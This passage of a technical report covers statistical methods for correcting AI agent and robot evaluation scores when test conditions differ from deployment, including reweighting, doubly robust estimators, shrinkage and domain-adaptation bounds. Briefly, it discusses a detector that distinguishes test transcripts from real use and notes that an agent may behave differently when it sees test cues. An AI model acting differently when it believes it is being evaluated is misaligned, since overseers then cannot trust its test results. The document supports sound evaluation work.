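The second factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. If the company pools its 2,000 test cases with 500 requests, the pool contains 400 hard test cases and 250 hard requests, so a good classifier gives each hard case a 250/650 probability of coming from deployment. The odds are 250/400, or 0.625, and the company can multiply them by 2,000/500 to recover the weight of 2.5 without scoring any of the requests.

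The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is harder than putting most cases in the right class. For example, a change from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) describes estimating this ratio as a core difficulty of the approach. The guarantee of Li and colleagues requires a known ratio, so it would not apply to estimated weights.

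Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case found in deployment has some chance of appearing in the test set. If a classifier separates the two settings too well, that is a sign of poor overlap. Suppose an evaluator built weights from the verdicts of the test detector used by Williams and colleagues, which labelled at least 98.9% of test transcripts and 5.38% of production conversations as evaluations. At 98.9%, the 1.1% of test transcripts labelled as real use would each have a weight of 86, and the rest a weight of about 0.05. An estimate from 2,000 test cases would then be about as precise as one from 25 equally weighted cases. For the suites where the detector reached 100%, reweighting would be impossible because no test transcripts were labelled as real use.

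The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. If such a cue doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds, the evaluator should leave it out of the features, because including it inflates the weights without removing any bias. If the agent behaves differently when it sees these cues, omitting them makes the shared-response assumption false, but including them leaves too little overlap for reweighting to work. The evaluator then needs either more realistic test cases or scores from deployment.

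Evaluators often clip extreme weights at some maximum. In the running example, a maximum of 2 would lower the hard tasks' weight from 2.5 to 2. After rescaling so that the weights average 1, the estimate becomes 72.2% and is as precise as one from about 1,460 cases, up from 1,280. This small gain in precision adds 2.2 points of bias towards the suite's mix. Clipping makes more sense when a few cases with huge weights dominate the estimate, but those cases represent the part of deployment that the suite covers worst. An evaluator who clips should therefore report the estimate at several limits, because an estimate that changes a lot with the limit depends mainly on a few cases.

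### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outsiders without deployment traffic have to take their mix of tasks from another source, and the WildChat forecasts by Williams and colleagues show how much this can reduce accuracy. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the researchers drew 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had the model regenerate the last response.

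The error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so an error of 2 means that the forecast was either double or half the actual rate. The difference between the average errors given earlier, 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic, is too large to be due to chance. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better, where guessing would give 50%. Forecasts this accurate can tell common failures from rare ones, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two models or for deciding whether a rate falls below a strict limit.

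The graders used the model's private reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour, but outsiders usually cannot read that either. Without it, the average WildChat error for those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although that increase could be due to chance.

The gap between 2.44 and 1.75 does not isolate the effect of the task mix. The forecasts from recent traffic used randomly chosen user turns, whereas the WildChat forecasts used the last response of each conversation. The WildChat histories also contain answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both sets of forecasts share any errors from the replay environment. If OpenAI published the share of its traffic on each topic, an outsider could reweight WildChat to match, which might close part of the gap. But reweighting cannot add kinds of conversation that WildChat lacks, such as those that depend on newer tools.

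### Covariate shift and label shift

Reweighting by features assumes that the gap is purely covariate shift. The mix of features x changes, but the chance of each outcome y given those features does not:

P_dep(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

The success rate in deployment is then the weighted test average, θ = E_test[w(x) · Y], where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A different assumption, called label shift, reverses the roles. The outcomes become more or less common, but the cases with a given outcome look the same as before:

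P_dep(x | y) = P_test(x | y)

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use pneumonia to explain the difference between label shift and covariate shift. During an outbreak more people are ill, but the disease still produces the same symptoms, so the label shift assumption holds. The covariate shift assumption fails because a cough is now more likely to mean pneumonia than it was before the outbreak. They cite an earlier observation that label shift suits problems where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the features cause the outcome.

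Under label shift, the evaluator can work backwards from any predictor ŷ computed from the features, because its error rates stay the same:

P_dep(ŷ) = Σ_y P_test(ŷ | y) · P_dep(y)

The evaluator measures the left side of the equation on unscored deployment cases and P_test(ŷ | y) on scored test cases, then solves for P_dep(y). If there are several possible outcomes, this requires inverting a confusion matrix, the table of how often the predictor gives each answer for each true outcome. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the right answer even if the predictor is biased, as long as the matrix is invertible and the test data include every outcome that occurs in deployment. The estimate is very noisy if the predictor can barely distinguish the outcomes. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes alternatives that penalise weights far from 1 or use maximum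 likelihood instead of inverting the matrix.

With two outcomes, the equation is the Rogan-Gladen formula for grader error. Anyone who corrects an automatic grader with error rates measured on the test suite is therefore already assuming label shift.

### Why unscored data cannot choose between them

The two assumptions can give very different answers from the same data. In the company's suite, 200 of the 1,640 successes are hard tasks (12.2%), as are 200 of the 360 failures (55.6%). In deployment, half of all requests are hard. Under label shift, the success rate must satisfy

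0.5 = 0.122 · θ + 0.556 · (1 − θ)

which gives θ = 13%. Covariate shift gives 70%. The true rate is 60%, and neither assumption is true, since hard tasks make up 29% of the agent's successes in deployment and 81% of its failures. Covariate shift comes much closer because difficulty helps to cause failure and not the other way round. That argument comes from knowing how the agent works. Nothing in the counts of routine and hard requests supports it.

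Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even with complete knowledge of the scored source data and the deployment features, an evaluator cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment without assumptions that determine how outcomes depend on features. Collecting more requests without scoring them therefore would not remove the need for such assumptions. They also construct an example in which the same data fit both covariate shift and label shift but the classifier's error differs between the two, so any method that estimates the error correctly in one case must get it wrong in the other.

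Unscored data can occasionally rule out label shift. If 70% of the customers' requests were hard, no success rate between 0% and 100% would satisfy the equation above, because even among the suite's failures, only 55.6% are hard. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because it is compatible with any mix of features that the suite covers.

Some methods that appear to make no assumption about the shift still rely on one. In Average Thresholded Confidence, proposed by Garg and colleagues, the evaluator finds the confidence threshold at which the share of test cases above it equals the classifier's test accuracy, then uses the share of deployment cases above that threshold as the estimate. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail for some kinds of shift, since their proof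 applies to every method. It assumes that a confident model is as likely to be right in deployment as in the test, which could easily be false for an agent with an unreliable test environment. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that the outcomes and a few features can change together, which is less restrictive than either assumption alone.

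Measuring how much the requests have changed can at least warn that performance may be worse. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared the data used to train models to follow instructions with the prompts that users later wrote, and found that larger shifts correlate with worse performance after deployment. A correlation across many models and datasets does not show how much a particular agent's success rate has changed.

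### Repairing the estimate with a few scored cases

Scored deployment cases can help distinguish label shift from covariate shift. If 36 of 60 random cases succeed, the 95% interval for the deployment success rate is 48% to 72%, which excludes the 13% estimated under label shift but not the 70% estimated under covariate shift. Sixty cases are too few to test the shared-response assumption with much confidence, and are more useful for correcting the estimate.

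The correction starts from an outcome model m(x), which predicts the chance of success from a case's features. The company can take its predictions from the suite, 0.90 for routine tasks and 0.50 for hard ones. *Improve Efficiency of Doubly Robust Estimator when Propensity Score is Misspecified* (2023) sets out the simplest use of such a model, which is to average its predictions over the unscored target cases. This again gives 70%. The next step is to add the model's average error on the scored cases, weighted to match the target mix:

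θ̂ = average of m(x) over all requests + average of v(x) · (Y − m(x)) over the scored cases

Here v(x) is the importance weight of a scored case. If the company drew its 60 cases at random from deployment, every v is 1. With 30 routine and 30 hard cases, the model predicts 27 + 15 = 42 successes, but the agent succeeded on 36. The average error is therefore (36 − 42)/60 = −10 points, and the estimate becomes 70 − 10 = 60%. This correction is the rectifier again, with the prediction m(x) in place of a test run on a copy of the same request.

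The outcome model has a standard error of 5.5 points, compared with 6.3 for the 60 scores alone. The tuned correction with matched pairs reached 5.2, because copies of individual requests can also help predict which of two hard tasks will fail, but the outcome model doesn't need copies.

Weights matter when the company cannot score a random sample. Suppose it can score only the work of customers who volunteer, and 45 of the 60 volunteered cases are routine. The correct weights are 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for routine cases and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for hard ones. The table gives the average estimate with and without these weights, for a wrong outcome model and a correct one.

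| Outcome model | Correct weights | No weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the suite: 90% routine, 50% hard | 60% | 62.5% |
| Correct for deployment: 85% routine, 35% hard | 60% | 60% |

The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it is right on average, at least in large samples, if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. The evaluator does not need to know which one is correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, as in the top right cell.

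Double robustness does not protect against a difference that the company has not recorded. If the agent completed 45% of the volunteers' hard tasks but only 35% of all customers' hard tasks, perhaps because volunteers write clearer requests, the weighted estimate would still use the 45% rate and come to 65%. An outcome model trained on the volunteers' cases would contain the same error, so it could not correct the estimate.

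For the same reason, a doubly robust estimate that uses only test scores does not fix the company's original problem. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) develops such an estimator from a model of the expected loss and the probability that a case belongs to the source data. Applied to the suite, it would give 70% if either part were correct. Both parts assume that responses in the suite carry over to deployment, so making them more accurate does not remove the 10-point error. An evaluator considering a doubly robust method should therefore check where its scores come from.

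Ordinary prediction-powered inference assumes that the scored and unscored cases come from the same distribution. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) finds that existing versions lack a general way to handle a difference between the two distributions, and uses estimators from missing-data research to provide one. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does something similar for human ratings of AI outputs when the raters do not represent the target population and some ratings are missing. Its predictions come from a language model that plays the part of different raters. The method assumes that ratings are "missing at random", meaning that whether a rating is missing depends only on recorded features. This assumption would fail if, for example, customers stopped answering surveys because they were unhappy.

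With few scored cases, the evaluator should also keep both parts simple. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* notes that earlier theory for this approach covered only the limit of infinitely many samples. The paper gives bounds for finite samples, but they apply to training a predictor under covariate shift and do not guarantee the coverage of an interval computed from 60 cases.

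### Multi-step tasks

The situations an agent or robot encounters depend partly on its own actions. Suppose that at each step of a task, a working build (a version of the program that compiles) has a 2% chance of breaking in the test environment and a 6% chance in deployment, where other software changes more often. In both settings, the agent has a 20% chance of repairing a broken build at each step. Over a long task, the agent spends 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20) ≈ 9% of its steps with a broken build in the test environment and 0.06/(0.06 + 0.20) ≈ 23% in deployment. If the requests and starting files were identical in both settings, weights based on them would not correct for this difference.

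An evaluator who knows the probability of every action could weight whole episodes, usually so that records of an old policy can stand in for a new one. An episode's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability. Even small differences between the policies compound quickly. If the old policy chooses between two actions equally at each step and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, 2,000 recorded episodes are about as precise as 280 unweighted ones when each lasts 50 steps, and less precise than a single one when each lasts 200.

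Marginalized importance sampling avoids this product by weighting individual steps. The weight for each combination of state and action is its share of steps in the target setting divided by its share in the available data. In the build example, steps with a broken build would have a weight of about 2.5 and all others about 0.85, regardless of the task's length.

In 2023, Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, applied this idea to the gap between a simulator and a real robot. They have a policy that they can run freely in the simulator, plus real recordings of the robot moving under some other form of control. Their procedure, β-DICE, works roughly as follows:

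1. Run the policy in the simulator and record which states and actions it visits.
2. Estimate how common each of these is in the simulator relative to the real recordings. Samples from both sides are available, so the ratio β can be learned directly, much as with the classifier above.
3. Weight the real recordings by β. They now represent steps that start where the simulated policy goes but continue according to real physics.
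4. Find weights w for the simulated steps that are consistent with those real transitions.
5. Average the simulated rewards, the scores for individual steps, using the weights w.

The fourth step works because the share of time a system spends in a state must equal the share that starts there plus the share that arrives from elsewhere. In the build example, the real breakage and repair rates alone determine the 23%. Splitting the problem also separates its two difficulties. The ratio β can be learned directly, even though it may be large. Only w has to be learned indirectly, and it should stay close to 1 if the simulator is reasonably good.

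The method applies the shared-response assumption to single steps instead of whole tasks. Katdare and colleagues allow the simulator's physics to be wrong but assume that taking the same action in the same state gives the same reward in both environments. This is plausible for a robot whose reward is its distance from a target. For the coding agent, the assumption would require recording everything about the state that affects the outcome, including file contents.

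The researchers tested the method on a Kinova robot arm. They recorded people moving the arm by remote control, then used the recordings and the simulator to predict how well an automatic controller would move the arm to a given position. Averaged over 10 positions, the mean squared error of the predictions was 62% lower than with the simulator alone. Three existing methods that used only the real recordings had errors about three times as large as the simulator's, so the simulator added a lot of information.

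In four artificial experiments, where a second simulator with altered settings stood in for the real world, the improvement over the unaltered simulator was far larger, by a factor of about 26 to about 40,000. The researchers had typically chosen settings that made the simulator's own prediction wrong by 9% to 45%, which left more to correct. Accuracy declined as the two environments differed more, and the decline became significant once the difference exceeded 60%. The real-world test is encouraging but covers one arm, one controller and one simple task. The method also needs recordings that cover the states the policy will visit, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Katdare and colleagues list confidence intervals for the weights as future work.

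Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, do provide intervals, for a slightly different problem. They have real episodes recorded under an old policy and want to know how a new one would perform in the same environment. They train a generative model on the real episodes and use it to simulate new ones under the new policy. Their estimator for average performance, DR-PPI, has the same form as the correction above:

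θ̂ = average simulated return + average of (ρ · J − simulated return from the same start)

J is the return, or total reward, of a real episode, and ρ is its weight, the product of action probabilities. The first average covers new simulated episodes, and the second covers the real ones. The method uses cross-fitting to keep the generative model's training data separate from the data used to correct it.

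The researchers tested this method on three simulated problems and one set of hospital records. The table compares the widths of the method's 95% intervals with those from importance sampling on the real episodes alone, using the narrower of two standard versions of importance sampling.

| Problem | True value | Real episodes only | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −428.5 | 1,930 | 1,918 |
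| Sepsis treatment | −0.56 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| Running robot | 1,976 | 272 | 282 |
| Potassium treatment, hospital records | 0.746 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

In repeated trials, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. But the simulated episodes clearly narrowed the interval only for sepsis, and they slightly widened it for the robot and the hospital records. The width of the inventory interval is more than four times the size of the true value. The weights ρ probably account for much of this width, since better simulated episodes do not reduce the noise that ρ · J adds. Mandyam and colleagues report that the method works best when the environment is random and the generative model is good.

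Adding the simulated episodes to the real ones gave much narrower intervals, but these missed the true value in all four problems. For sepsis, the interval was only 0.008 wide. The intervals with correct coverage, however, may be too wide to support a decision.

Several practical choices weaken the guarantee. The method assumes that the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take. The researchers also clip the largest weights at a limit proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, but their theory does not account for the resulting bias. Errors in the old policy's action probabilities can also lower coverage. In the inventory problem, where each of 11 actions had a probability of about 9%, errors of one percentage point for most actions lowered coverage to 90%, and errors of two points lowered it to 82%. The researchers also suggest using whichever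 of the DR-PPI and real-only intervals is narrower, which can lower coverage further.

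## Correcting results for separate conditions with few cases each

To learn which kinds of work the agent handles well, the company needs a corrected success rate for each condition, because the overall rate combines them. A condition is a group of cases that share a recorded feature, such as the type of software or the programming language. In this invented breakdown, half of the customers' requests concern web applications and half concern data pipelines.

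| | Web applications | Data pipelines | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on test copies | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| True success in deployment | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Estimate with the overall rectifier | 65% | 55% | 60% |

The overall rectifier of −10 points gives the right average, but the estimate is 15 points too low for web applications and 15 too high for data pipelines. The test environment itself underrates the agent on web applications and overrates it on data pipelines, which the average doesn't show. Badithela and colleagues likewise compute a single rectifier from scenes they select uniformly at random. Their guarantee covers the mean over all scenes, not the robot's success rate with a particular object or in dim light.

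Estimating a separate rectifier for each condition, the obvious remedy, requires far more pairs. If the company's 60 pairs are spread evenly over 12 programming languages, each language has five. If the variance of Y − F within each language is 0.19, about the same as in the whole sample, a rectifier estimated from five pairs has a standard error of √(0.19/5) = 0.195, or 19.5 points. Even if the true difference were −10 points in every language, the lowest of the 12 rectifiers would typically be around −42 points and the highest around +22.

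Medical researchers have the same problem when they ask whether a drug works equally well in every group of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) covers trials with roughly 10 to 30 such groups and lists difficulties including imprecise estimates and a tendency to over-interpret the extreme ones.

### Partial pooling

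Partial pooling is a compromise between one rectifier for everything and a separate one for each condition. It moves each condition's own average towards the overall one, and moves it further when the condition has few pairs. If d is the condition's average difference and r the overall rectifier, the pooled correction is

b = r + w · (d − r), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here σ² is the variance of Y − F within a condition, n is the number of pairs in that condition, and τ² is the variance of the true differences between conditions. The weight w is close to 1 when the condition has many pairs or conditions differ a lot, and close to 0 when the condition's average is mostly noise.

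In one of the 12 languages, the agent passed two of the five cases in the test but failed them in deployment, and the other three agreed. The average difference is −0.40. With an overall rectifier of −0.10, a within-condition variance of 0.19 and a between-condition variance of 0.02,

w = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.19/5) = 0.345

b = −0.10 + 0.345 × (−0.40 + 0.10) = −0.20

So the company should lower this language's test result by about 20 points, not 40 or 10. If the variances are right and the overall rectifier is known exactly, the pooled correction has a typical error of 11.4 points over many such conditions, compared with 14.1 for using the overall rectifier everywhere and 19.5 for using separate rectifiers. With five pairs per condition, ignoring the differences between conditions is therefore more accurate than estimating each one separately, but at ten pairs separate rectifiers become more accurate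 than the overall one.

The company also has to estimate τ². Twelve averages of five pairs give a poor estimate, and about one time in five they would vary less than expected from noise alone, which would suggest that τ² is zero. The pooled correction would be −0.13 with τ² = 0.005 and −0.30 with τ² = 0.08. A Bayesian hierarchical model averages over plausible values of τ², which gives intervals that better reflect the uncertainty in τ², but when there are few conditions the results depend on the prior assumption about τ².

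Conditions can also overlap, since each request has a language, a difficulty and a customer. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* distinguishes one-way models, which pool over one grouping at a time, from global models, which fit all the groupings together. Both are shrinkage methods, and the paper cites evidence from identical late-stage drug trials that such methods can predict results better than standard estimates.

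*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines this idea with prediction-powered inference. The method first corrects the predictions within each problem, then shrinks each corrected estimate towards the original predictions. It chooses the amount of shrinkage by minimising an unbiased estimate of the total error. For the company, this would mean shrinking each language's rectifier towards zero instead of towards −10 points. That suits predictions whose errors average out across problems, but not a test environment that overstates the agent's performance in nearly every language. To address this, the company could first apply the overall rectifier to all the test results. Li and Ignatiadis prove that their tuning is optimal only asymptotically, and the method is intended for large-scale applications, so it may work less well with only a dozen languages.

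### Exceptional conditions

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the scores, the company has no reason to expect one condition's difference to be larger than another's. Statisticians call such conditions exchangeable. The usual model also assumes that the true differences follow a bell curve around their mean.

This assumption may not hold for one language. If its customers work behind a firewall that stops the agent from installing packages, the true difference there might be −60 points. The pooled correction from five pairs would average −27 points, leaving the estimate 33 points too high. With the same variances, the company would need 86 pairs in that language to bring the pooled correction's bias below 5 points. The language's own average would be noisy but unbiased. Pooling makes the correction less accurate than a condition's own average when the condition's true difference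 is more than about 28 points from the overall one, which is twice the standard deviation between conditions.

This is compatible with a famous result in favour of shrinkage. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes how James and Stein showed that, when three or more means are estimated at once, the separate averages are "inadmissible", meaning that another estimator does at least as well whatever the true means are, and sometimes better. But that result concerns the total squared error over all the means. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that it does not guarantee an improvement for any particular mean. It therefore offers little reassurance to an evaluator who cares most about the worst condition.

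If the company knows about the firewall in advance, it should record network access as a feature and pool the affected requests only with one another. A model with heavier tails than a bell curve also helps, because it shrinks extreme averages less. Neither method is enough for a condition that is exceptional for an unknown reason and has only five pairs, since an average of −60 could also come from an ordinary condition by chance. More pairs from that condition would distinguish the two explanations.

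### Corrections that vary with the case

Instead of sorting cases into conditions, an evaluator can learn a function that predicts the difference from a case's features:

b(x) = E[Y − F | x]

The corrected prediction for a case is then F + b(x). Partial pooling is the version where x is only a category. A learned function can also use numerical features, such as the length of the request or the size of the codebase, and make predictions for combinations of features that never occurred among the pairs.

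The standard model of this kind comes from engineering. In 2001, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan wrote a real measurement as

Y = ρ · F(x, t) + δ(x) + noise

where F is the output of a computer model, t stands for its adjustable parameters, such as a friction coefficient, ρ is a scaling factor, and δ(x) is the discrepancy that remains even at the best parameter values. They modelled δ as a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar discrepancies. If a simulator overstates a robot's success with a 200-gram object, it probably does so with a 210-gram one too. Far from any real measurement, the estimated discrepancy returns to its prior average and its uncertainty grows.

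A well-known weakness of the model is that a wrong friction coefficient and a discrepancy term can explain the same measurements, so the data may determine their combined effect well without separating them. This matters little for predicting outcomes under conditions like those already measured, but more for new conditions, where explanations that fit the existing measurements equally well can give different predictions.

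Learning a function also takes more data than learning an average. In the running example, the true correction is −5 points for routine tasks and −15 for hard ones. With 30 pairs of each kind, the estimated gap between the two corrections has a standard error of about 11 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap itself. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 300 pairs in total. With only 60, a flexible function of many features would mostly fit noise, so the company should shrink it strongly towards a constant.

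If the company fits b(x) on some pairs and adds the average error that remains on the others, as with the outcome model in the previous section, a poor fit makes the estimate of the overall average less precise but does not bias it. The estimates for individual conditions can still be biased, because the remaining errors can average zero overall while b(x) is 15 points too high for one condition and 15 points too low for another.

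### The guarantee of a conformal interval

Conformal prediction can put an interval around a learned correction without assuming that the function is any good. *Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding* (2024) describes the usual version, split conformal prediction. Adapted to matched pairs, it has four steps:

1. Divide the pairs at random into a training set and a calibration set of size m.
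2. Learn b(x) from the training set.
3. For each calibration pair, compute the absolute error |Y − F − b(x)|.
4. For a 90% interval, take the error with rank 0.9 · (m + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Call it q, and predict that a new case's score will lie within q of F + b(x).

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration pairs, its error is equally likely to take any rank among their errors. The interval therefore contains the new case's score with a probability of at least 90%, whatever the sample size and however inaccurate b(x) is, though a poor b(x) makes the interval wider. If a simulator's scores are all exactly 10 points too high, an interval centred on the raw score has to extend 10 points in both directions, while one centred on the corrected score can be arbitrarily narrow.

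The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases. If rare conditions make up a tenth of the traffic, intervals could cover the score in 94% of cases from common conditions and 54% of cases from rare ones, and still reach 90% overall. To guarantee 90% within each condition, the company would have to calibrate each one separately, using at least nine calibration pairs per condition. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of errors available, so five pairs are not enough even if the company uses none of them for training.

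The interval also covers the score of a single case, not an average, so it is nearly useless for pass-or-fail results. If the corrected prediction is 60%, the error is 0.4 after a success and 0.6 after a failure, and an interval wide enough to cover both rules out neither outcome. The method is more informative for graded scores, or when each unit is a whole condition with a measured success rate. If each language is a unit, the company would need nine of its 12 languages for calibration, leaving three to learn b(x). The interval would apply to the measured rate in another language resembling those nine, so it would not protect against the firewall either.

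Mandyam and colleagues propose a separate method for each target. DR-PPI estimates a policy's average performance, and CP-Gen uses conformal prediction for the policy's performance from a particular starting state. A hospital choosing a treatment rule needs the average, while a doctor asking how the rule would serve a given patient needs something closer to what CP-Gen provides.

### Adapting the simulator

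All the corrections so far leave the test environment as it is. The company could instead use its deployment data to improve the environment, then run the agent there again. The improved environment can represent how one error leads to another over many steps, which a correction to the final score cannot. It may also be useful for training.

*World Translation* (2026) adapted a robot simulator using only 20 minutes of real data. The researchers mounted a box with a loose ball inside on a four-legged Go2 robot, which made the robot's movements hard to simulate. They recorded the robot while driving it by joystick and used the recordings to learn a translation from simulated to real dynamics. The recordings had to cover the relevant kinds of movement but did not have to match particular simulated runs. The researchers then retrained the robot's controller with the translated dynamics. On the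 real robot, it followed turning commands with an error of 0.18 radians per second, the lowest of the methods they compared. This is good evidence that the translation improved the training environment, but the researchers did not measure how accurately the adapted simulator would predict a given controller's success rate.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* adapts simulators for evaluation by narrowing the differences from reality in robot control and camera images, without building an exact replica of each scene. In more than 1,500 paired evaluations, covering two robot types and eight families of tasks, simulated and real performance correlated strongly. Such a correlation helps to rank policies but does not rule out a large bias. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe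 that robotics researchers have not widely adopted simulation benchmarks as reliable proxies for real evaluation, despite recent gains in realism and diversity.

Some errors remain however much data the evaluator collects. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (2026) divides a simulator's error into a shift between calibration and deployment, which randomised experiments can identify, and a residual due to the simulator's mathematical form, which no further interaction can reduce. For example, a simulator that treats every object as rigid will mispredict how a robot grips a sponge, whatever parameter values it uses. Correcting the scores can still remove the average effect of such an error.

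Another option is to leave the simulator unchanged and reweight its individual steps. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (2021) estimates a transition ratio, the probability of a change of state in the real environment divided by its probability in the simulator. In the earlier example of the coding agent, a working build had a 6% chance of breaking in deployment and 2% in the test, so a step on which it breaks has a ratio of 3, and a step on which it keeps working has a ratio of 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. The paper tests the method on three simulated problems and a robot arm with seven joints, estimating the arm's performance from the simulator and remotely collected recordings. The method corrects errors in the environment's dynamics but not in how the two settings score a finished task.

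The company should not use the rectifier's pairs for any adaptation, for the same reason that it should not rework test copies after seeing their scores. Setting other pairs aside for adaptation leaves fewer for the rectifier. If the company sets aside 20 of its 60 pairs, the correlation has to rise from 0.58 to about 0.75 for the remaining 40 to give an equally precise estimate, assuming unlimited test-only cases. Recordings that nobody has to score, like the 20 minutes of joystick driving, are a better source for adaptation because they leave all 60 pairs for the rectifier.

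### The domain-adaptation bound

A third possibility is to adapt a performance predictor, a model that predicts from a request whether the agent will succeed. The company could train it on thousands of test results and then adjust it with the few scored deployment cases. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues studied algorithms that minimise a weighted combination of the errors on both kinds of data. In their theory, giving more weight to the deployment cases reduces the bias from the test results but makes the predictor depend more on a small sample.

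Machine learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation, and a well-known bound describes what the test data alone can achieve. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a predictor h from some class H. In this report's notation, the bound is

ε_dep(h) ≤ ε_test(h) + ½ · D + λ

where ε_dep(h) and ε_test(h) are the predictor's error rates in deployment and in the test environment. D measures how different the cases look to predictors in H. To compute it, take any two predictors from the class, compare how often they disagree in the two settings, find the pair for which this differs most, and double the difference. The last term is the joint error,

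λ = min over h′ in H of [ε_test(h′) + ε_dep(h′)]

which is the smallest total error that any single predictor in the class can achieve on the two settings. Let h* be that predictor. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how the term arises from the triangle inequality. The error of h in deployment is at most its rate of disagreement with h* there plus the error of h* there. In the test environment, the rate of disagreement between h and h* is at most the sum of their errors. Combining the two gives

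ε_dep(h) ≤ ε_test(h) + [disagreement in deployment − disagreement in test] + ε_test(h*) + ε_dep(h*)

Measuring the disagreement between two predictors takes only unscored requests, because nobody has to know which predictor is right. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) confirms that unscored samples are enough to estimate the difference between the settings. But ε_dep(h*) compares predictions with real outcomes, so it cannot be estimated from unscored requests alone, however many there are.

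In the running example, let H contain the four rules that predict success or failure from difficulty alone. The rule "every task succeeds" is wrong exactly when the agent fails, so its error is 18% in the suite and 40% in deployment. Hard tasks make up 20% of the suite and 50% of deployment, so ½ · D is 0.30. The best joint rule predicts success on routine tasks and failure on hard ones. Its errors are 18% in the suite and 25% in deployment, so λ is 0.43. The upper bound on the agent's failure rate in deployment is therefore 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.43, or 91%.

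That is true but doesn't help the company, which could not have calculated it anyway. If the agent did equally well in both settings on each kind of task, λ would be 0.48. If it succeeded on 15% of customers' routine tasks and 65% of their hard ones, λ would be 0.78. The requests and the test scores are the same in all three cases. λ also doesn't measure the change in response, since it is larger here with no change than with the true change. It also reflects every outcome that difficulty cannot predict.

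*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) points out that the joint error, λ, makes the bound loose and is usually intractable to compute. Its bound replaces λ with the distance between the true responses in the two settings. In the example, that distance is the smaller of the averages of |Y(x) − F(x)| over the two task mixes, which is 0.07. The bound then falls to 55%. This is far more useful, but measuring the distance requires scored deployment cases, which the company could use for a rectifier instead.

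Researchers often try to shrink the bound by training the predictor on features that look alike in both settings, which reduces D but can raise λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which a network trained this way had a much higher joint error than an ordinary pretrained one. If the company dropped every feature that shows a request is sparse, customers' requests would look more like the suite's, but the predictor would lose information about whether the agent will succeed. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) notes that adaptation without scores from the target can be impossible even under strong assumptions.

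### Biased test results or a few real cases

When a condition has very few real cases and no usable copies, the company may do better to report the test result and ignore the condition's deployment scores. If the test bias is 0.10 and the outcome variance is 0.24, the test result has a squared error of 0.10² = 0.01, ignoring its small sampling error, and the average of n real cases has an expected squared error of 0.24/n. These are equal at n = 24, so with fewer real cases the test result is more accurate on average.

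By the same reasoning, the test result is as informative as 24 real cases, and the best way to combine it with 60 real cases is to count it as 24 more. If the agent succeeds on 70% of the test cases and 60% of the real ones, the combined estimate is (24 × 70 + 60 × 60)/84, or 62.9%, with a typical error of 5.3 points instead of 6.3. But this calculation requires the size of the bias, which the company does not know.

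Oberst and colleagues examined what happens when the evaluator has to estimate the bias from the same data. Their main setting is medicine, where a small randomised trial gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, and a large set of patient records gives a precise one that may be biased. The best weight on the biased estimate is

λ* = (σ_u² − σ_bu)/(μ² + σ_u² + σ_b² − 2σ_bu)

where μ is the bias, σ_u² and σ_b² are the variances of the unbiased and biased estimates, and σ_bu is their covariance. The simplest approach replaces μ² with the squared difference between the two estimates. If the estimates are independent, however, that difference is at least as noisy as the unbiased estimate itself. Estimating the bias is therefore at least as hard as estimating the target.

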